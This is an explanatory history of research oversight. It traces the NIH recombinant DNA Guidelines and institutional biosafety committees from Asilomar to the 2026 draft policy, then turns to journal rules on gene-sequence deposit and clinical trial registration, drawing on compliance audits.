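In June 1973, biologists at a Gordon Conference, a small research meeting, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of their own work. New techniques let researchers join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, and the biologists worried that somebody might accidentally make a harmless microbe dangerous. This work came to be called *recombinant DNA* research. Its review started with the researchers' own alarm, whereas review of research on human subjects had started with one hospital's rule for its doctors. Within three years, review of recombinant DNA research was a condition of federal funding.

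### From a warning to a funding condition

The Academy gave the question to a panel led by Paul Berg, whose group at Stanford had helped develop the technique. In a letter to *Science* in 1974, the panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. It also asked NIH to form a committee to write guidelines and proposed an international conference. NIH formed the committee, called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, in October 1974, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress.

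The Asilomar conference took place in California in February 1975. About 150 people attended, nearly all senior scientists, with a few lawyers, officials and journalists. Some critics had wanted technicians, custodians and other members of the public there too. The participants agreed that the research should go ahead, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. According to *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), an investigation by the magazine Undark, the official summary did not contain the word "regulation".

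NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, then the director, later recalled that the agency had not wanted to regulate the research but thought somebody had to monitor it. NIH required each institution to set up an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), modeled on the IRB. NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*, the summary of a December 2001 conference, records Fredrickson's view that scientists' gradual acceptance of IRBs had prepared them for IBCs.

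### How the Guidelines divided the work

The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, for the most hazardous work. Laboratories now call them biosafety levels 1 to 4. Researchers could also use biological containment, which meant working with strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people. For some experiments, they could choose between a stricter laboratory and a weaker strain.

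The national committee advised on the rules. From 1978, anyone could propose a change. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in open session, and the NIH director made the final decision. The local committees applied the rules. At first they mainly certified that laboratories had the right containment and staff the right training. The 1978 revision asked them to decide independently what safeguards an experiment needed and let them approve some experiments themselves. The local committees eventually had to have at least five members, two of whom had no other tie to the institution.

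Unlike the early IRBs, IBCs had a detailed federal document that specified the precautions for different experiments, so an outsider could say that an IBC had made a mistake.

The original Guidelines covered only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution with federal money for recombinant DNA research must now follow the Guidelines in all such research, including projects with no federal money. In the 1960s NIH had only hoped that universities would extend ethical review in this way. Institutions that violate the Guidelines may lose funding. Companies without federal grants were free to ignore the Guidelines, though Johnson reported in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply.

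### Congress holds back, and Cambridge acts

Members of Congress tried to cover the companies as well. Their proposals in 1977 and 1978 included a moratorium until the risks had been assessed and a licensing system for researchers and laboratories. Four committees held hearings, and one bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached the floor. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had earlier proposed a national board for research on human subjects, wanted an independent commission to take over genetic engineering from NIH, and the major scientific organisations rallied to defeat the idea. A 1980 bill would only have required researchers not covered by the Guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on that either.

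*Innovation in biosafety oversight* attributes the failure of the bills partly to the success of the Guidelines. Lobbying probably mattered more. The Guidelines were barely two years old when the main bills failed, too early to know how well they worked.

Unlike NIH, cities could act against threats to public health regardless of who funded the research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, came to use this power. In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, and several of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with the university for years, learned of the dispute from a newspaper story. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released the Guidelines. One councillor, David Clem, complained that the same agency would encourage the research, fund it and enforce the rules.

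The council imposed a temporary moratorium and appointed a review board of nine citizens, who questioned experts on both sides for five months, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. The board included clerical workers, physicians and a sociologist. It reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead, on terms stricter than NIH's. The resulting ordinance banned P4 work, required all other work to follow the Guidelines strictly, and set up a city committee to oversee the institutions' own committees. It applied to private laboratories as well as Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had signed the Berg letter, complained to the university's provost that Cambridge forbade work that NIH allowed.

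A city with a strict rule seems to face the same problem as a strict journal, since companies can go elsewhere, as some did in California. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared public demands for regulation in other towns, and Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville.

Around Boston the opposite happened. In 1980 Biogen was looking for a site near Harvard and MIT, and its managers found nearby towns without rules less predictable than Cambridge. According to an internal document, the battle in Cambridge had already "been fought". Biogen even helped to revive the ordinance. Its enquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and the city's committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but insisted that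 the city not reconsider its permit every year. The council passed a revised ordinance in April 1981.

The Genetics Institute, founded by a Harvard biochemist, tried two other cities before moving to Cambridge in 1982. Somerville had no ordinance, and when the company proposed a laboratory there, 200 residents turned up and the city seemed ready to prohibit the research. The company next found space in Boston, where it faced another neighbourhood campaign and another new ordinance. Banks later asked for proof of the city's approval before lending for laboratories, and from the early 1990s the industry's state association offered towns a model ordinance that resembled the one in Cambridge. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA.

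Undark reports that few other municipalities followed Cambridge, which seems true of the country as a whole. In the Boston area, companies with large sums to invest were willing to accept strict rules in exchange for stable ones.

### The rules loosen

NIH was relaxing its rules while Massachusetts towns were adding their own. By 1978 officials had concluded that the original Guidelines were stricter than necessary. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies. Many researchers using K-12 could now notify their IBC instead of sending NIH the details of their experiments. In July 1981, after a letter from IBC representatives, NIH exempted research with K-12 altogether.

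In April 1981 Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, went further and proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The national committee debated several versions. In February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for an alternative by Susan Gottesman, who had chaired a working group on the question. Her version kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By 1987 about a sixth of the research that the 1976 text had covered still needed a committee's approval in advance.

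In a 2001 summary, NIH noted that many of the feared harms had never materialised, and gave part of the credit to scientists who had followed the Guidelines. It is hard to prove that the Guidelines made a difference. In 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from the sewers. Biogen maintained that the bacteria were not dangerous. If that was true of most recombinant organisms, the Guidelines deserve little of the credit. Schrag made a similar argument about IRBs and interviews.

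Loosening the Guidelines made them easier to follow, because scientists had fewer forms to fill in for experiments that nobody thought dangerous any longer. This was possible because one body controlled the text and had a procedure for revising it.

### What the committees told Congress's auditors

In May 1987 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH. It promised them confidentiality, and 261 (84%) replied. Of these, 205 were at universities and other public-sector institutions, which generally had to follow the Guidelines, and 56 were at companies, most of which had volunteered. GAO concluded in *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) that both groups generally complied and that the registered companies followed the Guidelines more closely.

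| Chairs' answers to GAO | Public sector | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Had adopted emergency plans for accidents | 41% | 73% |
| Had inspected laboratories in the past two years | 61% | 82% |
| No full meeting on recombinant DNA in the past two years | 25% | 9% |
| Rarely or never refused approval | 93% | 98% |
| Thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing review went on without the committee's knowledge | 35% | 26% |

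The companies' record is better partly because of which ones registered. GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing this research had registered, presumably the more careful ones.

Some of the committees that never met had nothing to discuss, since 10% of public-sector institutions did no recombinant DNA research in those two years. Even if all of those institutions were among the 25% whose committees never met, about 15% of public-sector committees went two years without a full meeting while their institutions were doing such research. Much of that research may have been exempt by then. The rarity of refusals is also ambiguous, as it was in Barber's survey of IRBs.

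The chairs had good reason to suspect that some research went unreported. GAO had earlier identified 25 universities where at least one researcher was considering releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment. At 16 of them, the chair said the committee had never reviewed such a proposal and did not expect to in the next two years. Some of the researchers may have dropped their plans, but probably not all of them did.

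One chair who expected no releases was at Montana State University. In June 1987, a month after the survey went out, the plant scientist Gary Strobel put altered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus to see whether they would control Dutch elm disease. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told him that he needed its approval first. He did not write to his biosafety committee until July. The university had formally set up that committee in December 1986, after several years of recombinant DNA research. The chair had written to every department asking about such projects, but Strobel had not answered.

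Strobel called the experiment "civil disobedience" and later admitted he had been wrong. The committee found that his bacteria probably contained no recombinant DNA, in which case he had broken the EPA's rules but not NIH's. Both the committee and an industry trade association demanded strict sanctions, which suggests that people in the field expected one another to submit such experiments for review. But the sanctions were light. The university's president reprimanded Strobel, and the EPA told him to get the committee's approval and a cosponsor before he applied again.

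### Asking for the minutes

GAO had to rely on what the chairs told it, as did researchers who surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of the committees that answered were not training their members, and that many were approving proposals without review by the full committee, both of which broke NIH's requirements. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. Undark does not give the number of replies, so the rate is unknown. The surveys may understate the problem, because institutions were reporting their own failings and those doing worse had less reason to answer.

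The Guidelines entitle the public to see a committee's minutes on request. In 2004, Edward Hammond, an activist who ran a group that monitored research on biological weapons, faxed requests to 390 committees. Many refused, and others had no minutes to send because they had not met. Hammond gave a congressional subcommittee the details in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007).

Utah State University's committee had approved at least 48 projects before it held its first meeting, which it called after his request arrived. Rockefeller University's committee had met once in 2003, to review one project, and before that in 1998. Mount Sinai Medical Center in New York said its minutes were available only to people who needed to know, and eventually admitted its committee did not meet. AlphaVax, a vaccine company with about $42 million in NIH grants, circulated documents by email and then wrote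 memos recording committee meetings that had never taken place. NIH allows members to discuss proposals by email, but under its *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*, they must meet to vote.

Committees that met could also make wrong decisions. Hammond reported that the committee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison approved work with complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at biosafety level 3, although the Guidelines required level 4. NIH, which was funding the research, did not notice.

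Hammond was a campaigner who chose his examples to make a case, but his second survey, in 2006, was more systematic. He asked every registered committee for three years of minutes, picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above, and compared their minutes with public databases of federal grants. At 68 of them, he found grants that seemed to need such a laboratory. Only two of the 68 had minutes showing that the committee had reviewed all of its institution's grants of this kind, and 27 (40%) had minutes showing no review of any.

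These figures show how little Hammond could confirm from the records, and they probably overstate the lack of review. A committee may have discussed a project but kept poor minutes, or recorded it under a name that Hammond could not match to a grant. Still, anyone checking whether the committees were doing their job, including NIH, would have had to use much the same records.

Companies had mostly stopped registering committees voluntarily. In 2006 only five of the 20 largest American biotechnology companies had a registered committee, and only two of those released their minutes. Both were in Cambridge, where the ordinance made the Guidelines compulsory. That November Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to send him minutes. By the following September eight had supplied at least some, and 17 had withdrawn from NIH's register, which they could do because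 registration was voluntary.

### Whether a funder can police its own grants

NIH did sometimes step in. In 2007 it decided that the committee at Virginia Tech was not working properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who had just joined the committee and later chaired it, told Undark that researchers there had been used to having their work rubber-stamped. He did not yet have tenure and had to tell senior colleagues that their work was not good enough. The experience convinced him that such committees could be effective with a dedicated chair and the university's support.

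NIH was more lenient with what is now the Venter Institute, a genome research centre in Maryland. In 2004, after a complaint from Hammond, the institute admitted that its committee had failed to review nine projects, some involving the bacteria that cause plague and glanders. NIH confirmed that the committee had since reviewed the projects, thanked the institute for its attention to compliance and closed the case. Hammond found no case in which NIH had suspended an institution's funding over its biosafety committee. An institution with a weak committee had almost no chance of being caught and was likely to face almost no penalty if it was.

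Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of NIH's science policy office, defended the system to Undark. She considered oversight part of responsible funding and thought NIH was well placed to provide it. Her staff answered thousands of enquiries a year and could intervene when they learned of a problem, but NIH did not audit the committees, "because that isn't really our role as a funder". Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant who had worked for the federal government, thought weak programmes were rare because an institution with a poor committee risked trouble.

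Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long criticised US biosafety policy, replied that NIH had handed the evaluation of research to the institutions that would carry it out, which he called a "built-in conflict of interest". He wanted Congress to replace the Guidelines with law and give enforcement to an independent agency. Clem had made much the same complaint to the Cambridge council in 1976. Ebright had served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and thought it worked well, but he objected to relying on every institution to be as careful. David Gillum, a former president of the biosafety officers' professional association, said that many of his colleagues would agree that NIH should perhaps not police itself.

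The outside members don't provide much of a check either. In 1987 genetic engineering was the most common background among them. Undark found in 2022 that many were still scientists or biosafety experts.

Since then a second conflict of interest has appeared. NIH had about 450 registered committees in 2001. By 2022 three companies were running more than 1,000 for a fee, mostly for clinics and firms testing gene therapies and similar products. One of the companies charged about $6,000 a year per committee. A company known for refusing proposals could lose clients, although an executive at Advarra, one of the three, told Undark that its pay did not depend on a committee's decision and that rubber-stamping would ruin its reputation.

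Undark ran a smaller version of Hammond's experiment in 2021, when it asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks none had sent any minutes. Four eventually did, including Rockefeller, and a fifth had some ready after nearly five months. The reporter sat in on three meetings and found brisk, specific discussion. At Columbia, a community member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study two dangerous coronaviruses could keep them apart. These institutions had let a reporter in, so they were probably better than average.

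### Public minutes and a draft policy

In most of the country, committees had to release their minutes only on request. Boston University, however, posted all of its minutes online, having promised full transparency after residents opposed its high-security laboratory. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* now requires institutions nationwide to publish the minutes of every committee meeting held on or after 1 June 2025. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2025), for a meeting on 3 November, list ten members present and three absent, which is the kind of information Hammond had spent years writing letters to get.

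The national committee no longer existed by then. NIH replaced it with a successor that first met in December 2019. Hammond (2020) complained in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that the change had attracted little notice outside American science.

In September 2025 NIH began to rewrite the whole system, and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend review to laboratory research on all *biohazards* that may threaten human health, including natural disease-causing microbes, toxins, prions, and genetically modified organisms other than plants. Under the current Guidelines, a laboratory can work with a dangerous natural virus without consulting its IBC if nobody alters the virus's genes, although other federal rules cover some of the most dangerous agents. The draft would apply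 to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money.

Many IBCs already reviewed biological hazards other than recombinant DNA without being required to. In GAO's 1987 survey, 42% of public-sector committees and 32% of company committees reviewed other hazards, but the question was broad, and some of these committees may have been reviewing radiation or animal care rather than microbes. In Hammond's 2006 sample of 100 institutions with high-containment laboratories, 60% of the committees also reviewed other biohazards, 33% reviewed only recombinant DNA, and the minutes of the remaining 7% were unclear. Institutions with such laboratories have more reason than most to review natural pathogens, so the figure for all committees was probably lower. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* nevertheless reports that most IBCs oversee other dangerous biological research, although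 NIH does not require it.

The practice had therefore spread to roughly half or more of the institutions before NIH proposed to make it binding. It had some help from NIH, which by 2006 was advising committees to review both kinds of work. NIH says the comments it gathered before drafting informed the wider scope. One set came from ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, which supported the extension and asked for IBCs to have the same authority and funding as IRBs. A member who answered the association's survey complained of "wildly" different interpretations of laboratory safety between institutions, and wanted NIH to consider an institution's safety record when awarding grants.

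The draft would also let one member or a subgroup approve listed kinds of low-risk research on the committee's behalf, as long as the full committee was told about each approval. The Guidelines do not allow this, as NIH (2026) notes in a table comparing the two texts, but committees had long done it anyway. In GAO's survey, the chair alone had made more than half of the decisions at about a fifth of the public-sector committees.

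Enforcement would become more like the system for research on human subjects. An institution could not begin research under the policy until NIH had approved its assurance, which would last for up to four years. It would have to post its minutes and incident reports online for at least five years, and tell NIH within 24 hours about laboratory-acquired infections and other serious incidents. The draft also requires NIH to check how institutions respond to incidents and to publish an annual summary of incidents, but not to carry out routine inspections. Detecting problems would still depend largely on institutions' own reports, although anyone could look online for committees that had posted nothing.

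In September 2026, NIH still described the policy as a draft on its website, and the comment period ran until 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH published a final version, so it cannot bind any institution before spring 2027. Until the policy takes effect, the much-amended 1976 Guidelines apply.

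## Gene-sequence deposition and clinical trial registration

Outsiders could rarely tell whether a review board or biosafety committee was doing its job, because its minutes might be missing, vague or secret. Journals require authors to deposit gene sequences in a public database and to register clinical trials before they start, and compliance with these two rules is much easier to check. The author receives a number for each deposit or registration and prints it in the paper, where the editor can look for it.

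### A database that depended on typists

A DNA sequence is the order of the chemical units, called nucleotides or bases, in a piece of DNA. Biologists write it using four letters, one for each type of base. New methods in the mid-1970s made sequences much easier to determine. In 1979 Walter Goad started a library of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and in 1982 it became GenBank, which NIH helped fund.

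GenBank's staff searched journals for figures that showed sequences and typed the sequences into a computer. A similar database at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg worked the same way. *Globalizing Genomics* (Stevens, 2018) describes how the two soon divided the journals between them and mailed each other magnetic tapes of their entries.

Even so, the typists fell behind. Cinkosky, Fickett and colleagues, who ran GenBank, report in *Electronic Data Publishing in GenBank* that in 1984 it processed about 1.38 million nucleotides, and that a sequence took more than a year on average to go from published article to database. The delay mattered because biologists mostly used the database to look for matches. If a newly sequenced human gene closely resembled a mouse gene already studied, the two probably did similar things. A biologist searching a database a year out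 of date could miss the match.

Some sequence data would never have reached the databases through journals. Journals had begun to limit the pages they gave to sequences, so authors left out the parts they found uninteresting, such as those that do not code for proteins. Researchers who studied sequences by computer often wanted the omitted parts.

### Proof of deposit

The database staff decided that authors should submit sequences themselves, before publication, and asked the editors of the journals that printed most of the sequences to require this. Many editors agreed because they wanted to free up the pages, and a sequence no longer counted as a discovery worth printing in full.

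A report by Congress's technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (1988), noted that at least one journal had agreed to require deposit for publication, citing a 1987 notice in *Nucleic Acids Research*. That journal required proof of deposit from its authors, and about a dozen others followed. By 1992, according to Stevens, the databases had persuaded a growing number of editors to do the same. *Nature* has required deposit only since 1996, according to *Promoting best practice in nucleotide sequence data sharing* (2020), published in its sister journal *Scientific Data*.

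Proof of deposit was an *accession number*, which permanently identifies one sequence or set of sequences in the database. GenBank and EMBL agreed on a numbering scheme so that they would never give the same number to different data. They also sent authors a joint form, which Stevens reproduces. The author filled it in and returned it with the manuscript and a clean copy of the sequence. The form included the number the data would have, which the author was asked to add in a footnote when the article's page proofs arrived. Readers could then use the number to retrieve the sequence.

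An editor could therefore enforce the rule without knowing anything about the gene. Complying was also easy for the author, since the databases provided free software for preparing submissions. Today GenBank usually supplies a number within two working days, according to *How to submit data to GenBank*, a guide from NCBI, the US centre that now runs the database. Authors who feared that a rival would analyse their data first could ask the staff to keep a sequence confidential until the article appeared. In terms of the earlier inequality, complying took little effort, detection looked likely, and the penalty was that the journal would not print the paper.

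Journals' deposit requirements had a large effect on GenBank. By 1992 about 95% of its data came directly from researchers. In 1990 its staff processed ten times as many nucleotides as in 1984, with an average delay of two weeks. Better software accounts for some of this, but the software needed authors to supply their data in electronic form. Human Genome News' *Managing Genome Sequence Data* (1994) reported that most journal editors by then required deposit before publication.

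"Most editors" must have meant editors of journals that published sequences. *Mandating Sharing* (1995), a survey of about 850 journals in science, medicine and engineering, found that only 132 had any policy on depositing data, sharing materials or supplying supplementary documents. Most of the others presumably had little need for a rule on gene sequences.

Journals rarely stated the consequences of breaking the rule. *Policies on Sharing Materials and Data of 56 Most Frequently Cited Journals*, a table adapted from the report of a committee on authorship in biology, shows that 53% of the life-science journals had a policy on depositing data. Only 2% of all 56 journals, which must be one journal, stated any consequences.

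### The papers that got through

In May 2005 the sequence databases' international advisers learned that some published sequences had no proper accession number and were missing from the databases. Danchin, Fujiyama and colleagues wrote to journal editors on the advisers' behalf, crediting the databases' success to the journals' strict deposition requirement and asking the editors to press authors again to comply.

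In *Data Sharing*, Noor, Zimmerman and Teeter (2006) checked compliance at six journals that explicitly required deposit. For each journal, they examined roughly six months of recent papers or the latest 30 that reported DNA sequences, and searched GenBank by gene, species and author. Depending on the journal, 3% to 20% of papers lacked an accession number, and 3% to 15% reported sequences that were not in the database. In a sample of 30 papers, 3% is a single paper, so the differences between journals may mean little.

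Compliance was at least 85% at every journal, and the search may have missed a few sequences under unexpected names. Noor and colleagues also found wrong accession numbers in several papers but did not count these errors as violations.

The investigators suspected that many authors had forgotten to deposit their sequences. If so, papers whose sequences were still missing should be newer on average than those that lacked only the printed accession number, because authors of older papers would have had more time to remember. In the one journal the investigators followed for a year, the dates differed in that direction, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.08). The investigators also knew from experience that some authors deliberately withheld sequences and refused to release them on request.

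The editors missed these cases because nobody at the journal considered the check their job. Reviewers and associate editors judged the science. Some journals asked office staff to enforce the rule, but the staff were often not scientists and could not always tell when a paper needed a number.

Noor and colleagues thought journals were unlikely to ban offenders from submitting again. They proposed a milder penalty, under which a journal would give the author a month's notice and then take the paper off its website until the sequence was public.

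A paper could also have a genuine accession number while its data remained unavailable to readers. Stevens found that in the early 1990s many sequences stayed under "hold until publication" in the databases long after the articles had appeared, because authors had not told the staff they were out. The staff considered scanning journals automatically to find these articles, but could not make it work.

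### A rule made by laboratories and funders

Journals could require deposit only when there was a paper to publish, but the Human Genome Project needed data much sooner. Its laboratories in several countries had to see one another's sequences to check quality and avoid repeating work. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put new human sequences into the public databases every day. The previous American policy, from 1992, had allowed laboratories six months to release their data.

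Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, traced the idea of sharing unfinished data to biologists who studied the nematode worm *C. elegans*, a small community that had done so since the 1970s. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the sequencing of the worm, also took up human sequencing and argued for the same practice there. The funders' backing was as important. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so countries that wanted to stay in the project had to adopt the practice. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own data-access policies.

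The custom of one research community became a condition of a very large project. Formal policies were in place by early 1998. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the principles as aspirational and flexible in practice. Daily release allowed outsiders to publish an analysis before the people who had produced the data, so later revisions set out how to use the data fairly. NIH has since written rapid release into the terms of many genomics grants, but for most biologists the deadline for releasing data remained the day of publication.

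### Trials that disappeared

Trial registration addressed a different problem, that doctors did not know which trials existed. If companies and journals mostly publish the trials in which a drug worked, the published evidence makes the drug look better than it is. Simes (1986), in *Publication Bias*, compared published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer with trials registered at the outset. The published trials showed that a combination of drugs prolonged survival, but the registered trials showed no significant advantage. Simes called for an international registry.

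A registry can also guard against a subtler bias if it records each trial's *primary outcome*, the measurement the researchers chose in advance to judge the treatment. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 64%, so researchers who can pick the primary outcome after seeing the results can report a success most of the time.

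In 1997 Congress required trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases to be registered, and in 2000 NIH opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The law had no specific penalty, and many companies ignored it. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that the company had published only one of at least five studies of its antidepressant Paxil in children and adolescents and had hidden the unfavourable ones. The company settled in August and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

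### Editors who acted together

The following month the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of about a dozen general medical journals including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* (2004) that its members would consider a trial for publication only if it was in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Researchers with older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register them. The registry had to be free to search, open to all registrants, and run by a non-profit body. At the time only ClinicalTrials.gov met these requirements.

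In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who worked on the registry, counted its entries before and after the deadline. The total rose 73% in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. Much of the increase was a backlog of trials already under way, but researchers kept registering new ones. In 2007 the committee reported more than 40,000 trials in the registry and over 200 new ones a week. The editors' threat is the obvious explanation for the increase in 2005, since no law changed in those months and the 1997 law had been in force for years.

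In May 2005, 10% of companies' trial registry entries gave a vague description in place of the drug's name, and by October only 2% did. Zarin and colleagues traced these entries to four companies. Of the studies that companies added between those months, 24% left the primary outcome blank, and the rest varied greatly in how specifically they described it.

A journal that required registration risked losing authors to journals that did not. The committee's members avoided this problem because they adopted the rule on the same day and were so prestigious that few researchers with an important trial would go elsewhere to avoid registering it. Less prestigious journals hesitated. Wager and Williams (2013), in *Hardly Worth the Effort?*, checked the instructions of 200 journals that published trials and found that only 55 (28%) required registration. The editors and publishers they interviewed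 feared losing papers to rival journals, and some also did not want to turn away sound research or trials from poorer countries. Researchers with unregistered trials could therefore still submit to many journals.

### From the journals' condition to law

Congress went further in September 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The law required sponsors to register most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, other than the earliest safety studies, and to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Sponsors who broke the law risked fines of up to $10,000 a day, and those with federal funding could lose grants.

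The editors had shown that researchers would register trials if they had to, and the registry could evidently handle the volume. But the law was also a response to scandals over drug companies' hidden data, which would probably have led to legislation even without the editors' requirement.

The law allowed registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrolled, which was later than the editors accepted. The editors' rule covered surgery, psychotherapy and other treatments that the FDA did not regulate, but it did not require anyone to publish results. In 2008, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the profession's main ethical code, began requiring registration before recruitment.

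### Late and vague registration

*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that leading journals published in 2008. Only 147 (46%) were adequately registered, meaning that the researchers had registered the trial before it ended and clearly stated the primary outcome.

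| State of registration | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 147 | 46% |
| None found | 89 | 28% |
| After the trial ended | 45 | 14% |
| Primary outcome missing or unclear | 39 | 12% |
| After the trial ended, and outcome unclear | 3 | 1% |

Even among the 147 adequately registered trials, the article's primary outcome differed from the one in the registry in 46 (31%). Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Some researchers may have had good reasons for the change, but such reasons would not favour significant results so consistently.

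Some of these trials had started before the editors' deadline, so a later audit is a fairer test. *Prospective Registration and Reporting of Trial Number in Randomised Clinical Trials* (Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues, 2020) examined 10,500 trial reports published in 2018 in more than 2,000 journals. About 71% included a registration number. Of the 7,218 trials whose dates could be compared, 42% had been registered before enrolling patients. Fewer than 30% of all the reports therefore included a number for a trial that was registered in time.

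Many researchers evidently registered their trials when they needed a registration number for the journal. An editor who checked only for the number would have let these papers through, although the registry shows the registration date beside the trial's start date. The committee later allowed exceptions, asking authors to explain a late registration and editors to explain why they had accepted it.

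### Results that nobody posted

Posting results takes more work than registering a trial, and sponsors must do it after the trial ends, when they may have little left to gain. Prayle, Hurley and Smyth (2012) made an early count of how many trials complied in *Compliance with Mandatory Reporting of Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015) made a much larger one in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined trials whose results were due after new regulations clarified the law in 2017, in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

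| Audit | Trials the law probably covered | Posted results within a year | Posted results by the time of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayle and colleagues | 738 | 22% | not counted |
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 | 13% | 38% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 | 41% | 64% |

The first two rows probably make sponsors look worse than they were, because the law let them delay reporting results for products that the FDA had not yet approved, and the auditors could not always identify those trials. The last row is more reliable, and it still shows over a third of trials without reported results.

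Companies did better than the public sector, as they had in GAO's survey of biosafety committees. In Anderson and colleagues' sample, 17% of company-funded trials met the deadline, compared with 8% of NIH-funded trials and 6% of those funded by other government bodies or academic institutions. Companies seeking drug approvals deal with the FDA regularly and have staff for such paperwork, while a university may leave it to an investigator who has moved on to the next grant.

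Enforcement was as rare as for biosafety committees. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the law passed. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported on 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had posted results late or not at all for about half of the trials, and NIH had continued to fund some of those researchers.

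European governments have since written similar requirements into law. An EU regulation that has covered all ongoing drug trials since 31 January 2025 requires public registration and a summary of results, normally within a year of the trial's end. Britain's new regulations, which took effect on 28 April 2026, also require sponsors to register drug trials and publish a summary of results within 12 months. It is too early to tell how many will comply.

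### What the number proves

An accession number is evidence that the author has already deposited the sequence, so readers can retrieve and use it by the time the paper appears. The databases' software can catch some impossible sequences, such as a coding region with a stop signal in the middle, but it cannot check whether the author sampled the species named on the form, so some errors get in. Biologists constantly search the databases for their own work, though, so they are likely to notice some of the mistakes, and a colleague who wanted a missing sequence may contact the author.

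A registration number is evidence only that somebody described a plan. To find out whether the plan came before the trial and whether the paper kept to it, an editor has to compare the registry entry with the manuscript. Registration also does not oblige anyone to write a paper. If a company abandons an unfavourable trial, no editor sees it, although registration was supposed to expose such cases. The registry does let outsiders count the missing results, and all the audits in the table depended on it.

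Registration may nonetheless have changed what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by NIH's heart institute. It found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) but only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). The later researchers had declared their primary outcomes in a public registry. This fits the idea that registration stopped them from choosing a favorable outcome afterwards, but treatments for heart disease had also improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show an advantage. Since the change began around 2000, the editors' rule of 2005 cannot have caused all of it.

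Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested how closely the most prominent journals read registry entries. In *COMPare*, they checked every trial published over six weeks in five of these journals, all members of the editors' committee, against the plan set out beforehand in the registry or the trial's protocol. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying that they were new. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

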